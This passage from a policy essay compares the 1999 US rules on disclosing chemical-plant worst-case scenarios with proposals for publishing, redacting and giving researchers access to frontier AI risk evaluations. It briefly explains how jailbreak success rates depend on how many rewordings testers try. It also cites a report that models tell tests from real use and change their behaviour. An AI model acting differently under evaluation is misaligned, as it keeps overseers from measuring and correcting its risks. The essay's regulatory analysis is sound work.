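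California already requires a summary, but the chemical programme shows why the law should also specify its contents. EPA and the Department of Justice found in 2000 that some plants' executive summaries included every OCA figure and others included few or none. For AI, the minimum could be the success rates with and without the model, the number of people tested, the margin of error and the exact model version. Vishwarupe and colleagues also recommend that researchers state whether they tested the model with its safeguards on or off, because that could completely change the result.

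A duty to publish bad results might discourage companies from looking for them. Kolt and colleagues raise this problem and suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report. A law could also require companies to run the tests, as EPA required every plant to calculate a worst case. The placement of the summary also matters, since mine owners improved safety after existing records were included in their financial reports. Customers would be more likely to see a summary on the page where they choose a model than on a separate policy website.

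The rule that restricted the form of OCA information but not the facts would transfer only in part. It would work well for test results, because an official who had read the confidential report could tell a legislative hearing that the model tripled novices' success rate, without handing over any pages. It would fail for methods, because a dangerous instruction is just as useful when paraphrased. An AI law would therefore have to restrict certain facts in any form, and list them narrowly enough that officials knew what they could still say. Some local officials refused to hold OCA information even though the law let them discuss it, and a vaguer rule would probably deter more of them.

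Checking readers' identity would be more useful for approved researchers than for casual visitors. The main question is who approves them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers mostly invited outside researchers to study risks that matched the company's own priorities. Some also used their terms of service to suspend the accounts of researchers who were testing models, and few had a proper appeals process. Under the 1999 Act, EPA rather than the plants approved researchers. That is a better starting point than letting each developer choose its examiners, although qualified people are scarce and many have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose requiring panel members to stand aside if they worked with the developer in the previous five years, and keeping logs of who saw what.

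The 1999 Act punishes only wilful disclosure, which is a sensible rule for an evaluator who mentions a test result in a talk by mistake. Its fines would need changing because they rise with the number of plants. At $5,000 for each developer's report, someone would face at most $50,000 for leaking the reports of ten AI companies, and $5,000 for leaking a single report with the most dangerous details. Carelessness with such a report could do as much harm as a deliberate leak, but loss of access or a civil penalty would be a fairer response to it than a criminal fine.

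The restrictions on chemical plant information would have ended if officials had missed the deadline for issuing the rules, but missing the six-year review of those rules had no consequence. An AI law could make each restriction expire unless officials published a review. Six years would be too long between reviews, because developers release new models several times a year. An annual review could report how many people had applied for access, how many had been refused and whether any restricted detail had since become public. Vishwarupe and colleagues also want the definition of a powerful model checked every year.

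### Where the comparison fails

The limit of ten plants a month protected the OCA because a national list needed 15,000 plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American companies produce the most advanced AI. Under the same limit, one visitor could read a report from each of them in a month, compared with 125 years for all the chemical plants. A lower limit would not help much, because one AI report might contain everything an attacker wanted, which no single plant's worst case did. An AI reading room would have to remove dangerous details from the reports before anyone read them.

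AI reports are also much harder to compare than chemical plans, because EPA fixed most of the plants' inputs and AI companies choose their own tests. Suppose two of them use the safeguards from the novice study, which let through 2 percent of dangerous requests. One company sends each request once and reports a failure rate of 2 percent. The other tries ten rewordings of each request and counts a failure if any of them works. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance, its failure rate is

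1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percent, for identical safeguards. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Chouldechova and colleagues that found this sort of mismatch in published comparisons of attacks on AI models.

A regulator could prescribe a standard test, as EPA prescribed nearly still air for worst-case scenarios. The choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but so was EPA's ten-minute release, and it still helped readers compare plants. The harder problem is that a model can react to the test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A company could also train its model to do well on a known set of questions. A regulator would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, which would make results from different years less comparable.

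Much of the 1999 arrangement depends on the fact that the people at risk from a chemical plant live near it. Residents had an unlimited right to read local plans, and anyone could look up whether an address was in a vulnerable zone. If a model helped someone make a weapon, almost everyone in the world might be in the vulnerable zone. Disclosure would not lower house prices around the developer's office, and no local committee would have a list of the people to warn. Fifty reading rooms spread across the country would also make little sense, because a resident of Ohio has no more reason than anyone else to read about a particular model.

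Customers, investors and employees could put pressure on a developer instead. *Whose Risks Count?* cites evidence that AI providers narrowed differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. This shows that companies can respond to publicity even without pressure from neighbours. But anyone could remeasure those error rates, which is not true of the chance of a rare catastrophe.

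Finally, the agencies in 2000 relied on the time it took to type up handwritten notes or combine public data. They were also not very worried about the plants' public meetings, partly because each company summarised its OCA in its own way, so the summaries would be hard to compile. Someone with a phone can now photograph a page of notes and have software transcribe it in seconds. A language model can extract the same few facts from hundreds of differently worded documents and write the program that combines them.

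Nobody seems to have measured how much faster this makes the work, but the agencies' assumptions are no longer safe, especially for redacted AI reports, where a reader might fill a gap from research papers, job advertisements and the company's other publications. Before releasing a report, a reviewer could use a capable model to try to reconstruct the missing parts. If it succeeded, the redaction would protect nothing, and the reviewer would have to remove more of the report or accept that the information was already public.

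### How much to publish

Supporters of a tiered system can argue that it separates a conclusion from the dangerous evidence behind it. The public learns what the developer found, and independent researchers check whether the evidence supports it. Very few people need to see an answer that would help someone build a weapon. Without the researchers, the public would have to trust either the company or the government, and the government is not always neutral. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), officials at a supposedly independent Commerce Department centre for AI safety were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

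The chemical record is the best reply to this argument. When commenters warned in 2000 that secrecy would breed incompetence and complacency, EPA and the Department of Justice agreed that it could, but said the plants' information would be "far from secret" because of the reading rooms. Two decades later, about ten people a year were visiting the federal rooms. An AI reading room could likewise let officials call information public when hardly anyone had read it. This objection is strong against the reading room but weaker against the researcher tier, because a few well-funded specialists can do useful work even if no one else applies.

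The case for fuller publication is that a company's claims are hard to judge from a summary. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as unusually cooperative disclosure, with a public technical report and outside evaluations. Even so, key sections of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders could not repeat the tests that mattered most. Secrecy can also spread beyond dangerous details. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations had to ask the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security. Commenters in 2000 argued that people without reliable figures would turn to exaggerated ones, and one added that these might lead a terrorist to overestimate the damage an attack would do.

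Publishing everything would still be a mistake, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous answer once thousands of people have copied it, and public scrutiny does not make the answer less useful to an attacker. But this argument applies to only a small part of a typical report. It does not justify hiding the number of volunteers, the scoring method or a company's reasons for release. A fair rule would make the developer justify each redaction to someone who can see the original text and overrule the developer. California's law has no such reviewer. In the scheme of Vishwarupe and colleagues, the confidential panel can move evidence that is not really sensitive into the public tier.

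People who want tighter secrecy can point out that every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak, and that one leak may be enough. They can also argue that governments are better equipped to handle the material. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in defence against weapons of mass destruction and secure computing that no company can match. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants risk information to reach the "right sets of actors" quickly. That group should be very small when the information is a working method of causing mass harm. The Congressional Research Service said restricting information might be the least costly way to reduce the risk of attacks on chemical plants, though it would make owners less accountable.

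This argument is good for the government-only file but much weaker for the rest of the report. Security clearances do not make officials independent or give them time to read, and Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs independence and technical competence as well as security. Hiding that a public model helps novices also gives limited protection, because an attacker can find out by using it. Secrecy protects more while the model is still inside the company, because attackers cannot try it and an announcement that it is unusually dangerous might encourage someone to steal it. The company could reasonably delay the public summary until it had secured the model, provided that an independent reviewer had already seen the evidence and the delay had a fixed end date.
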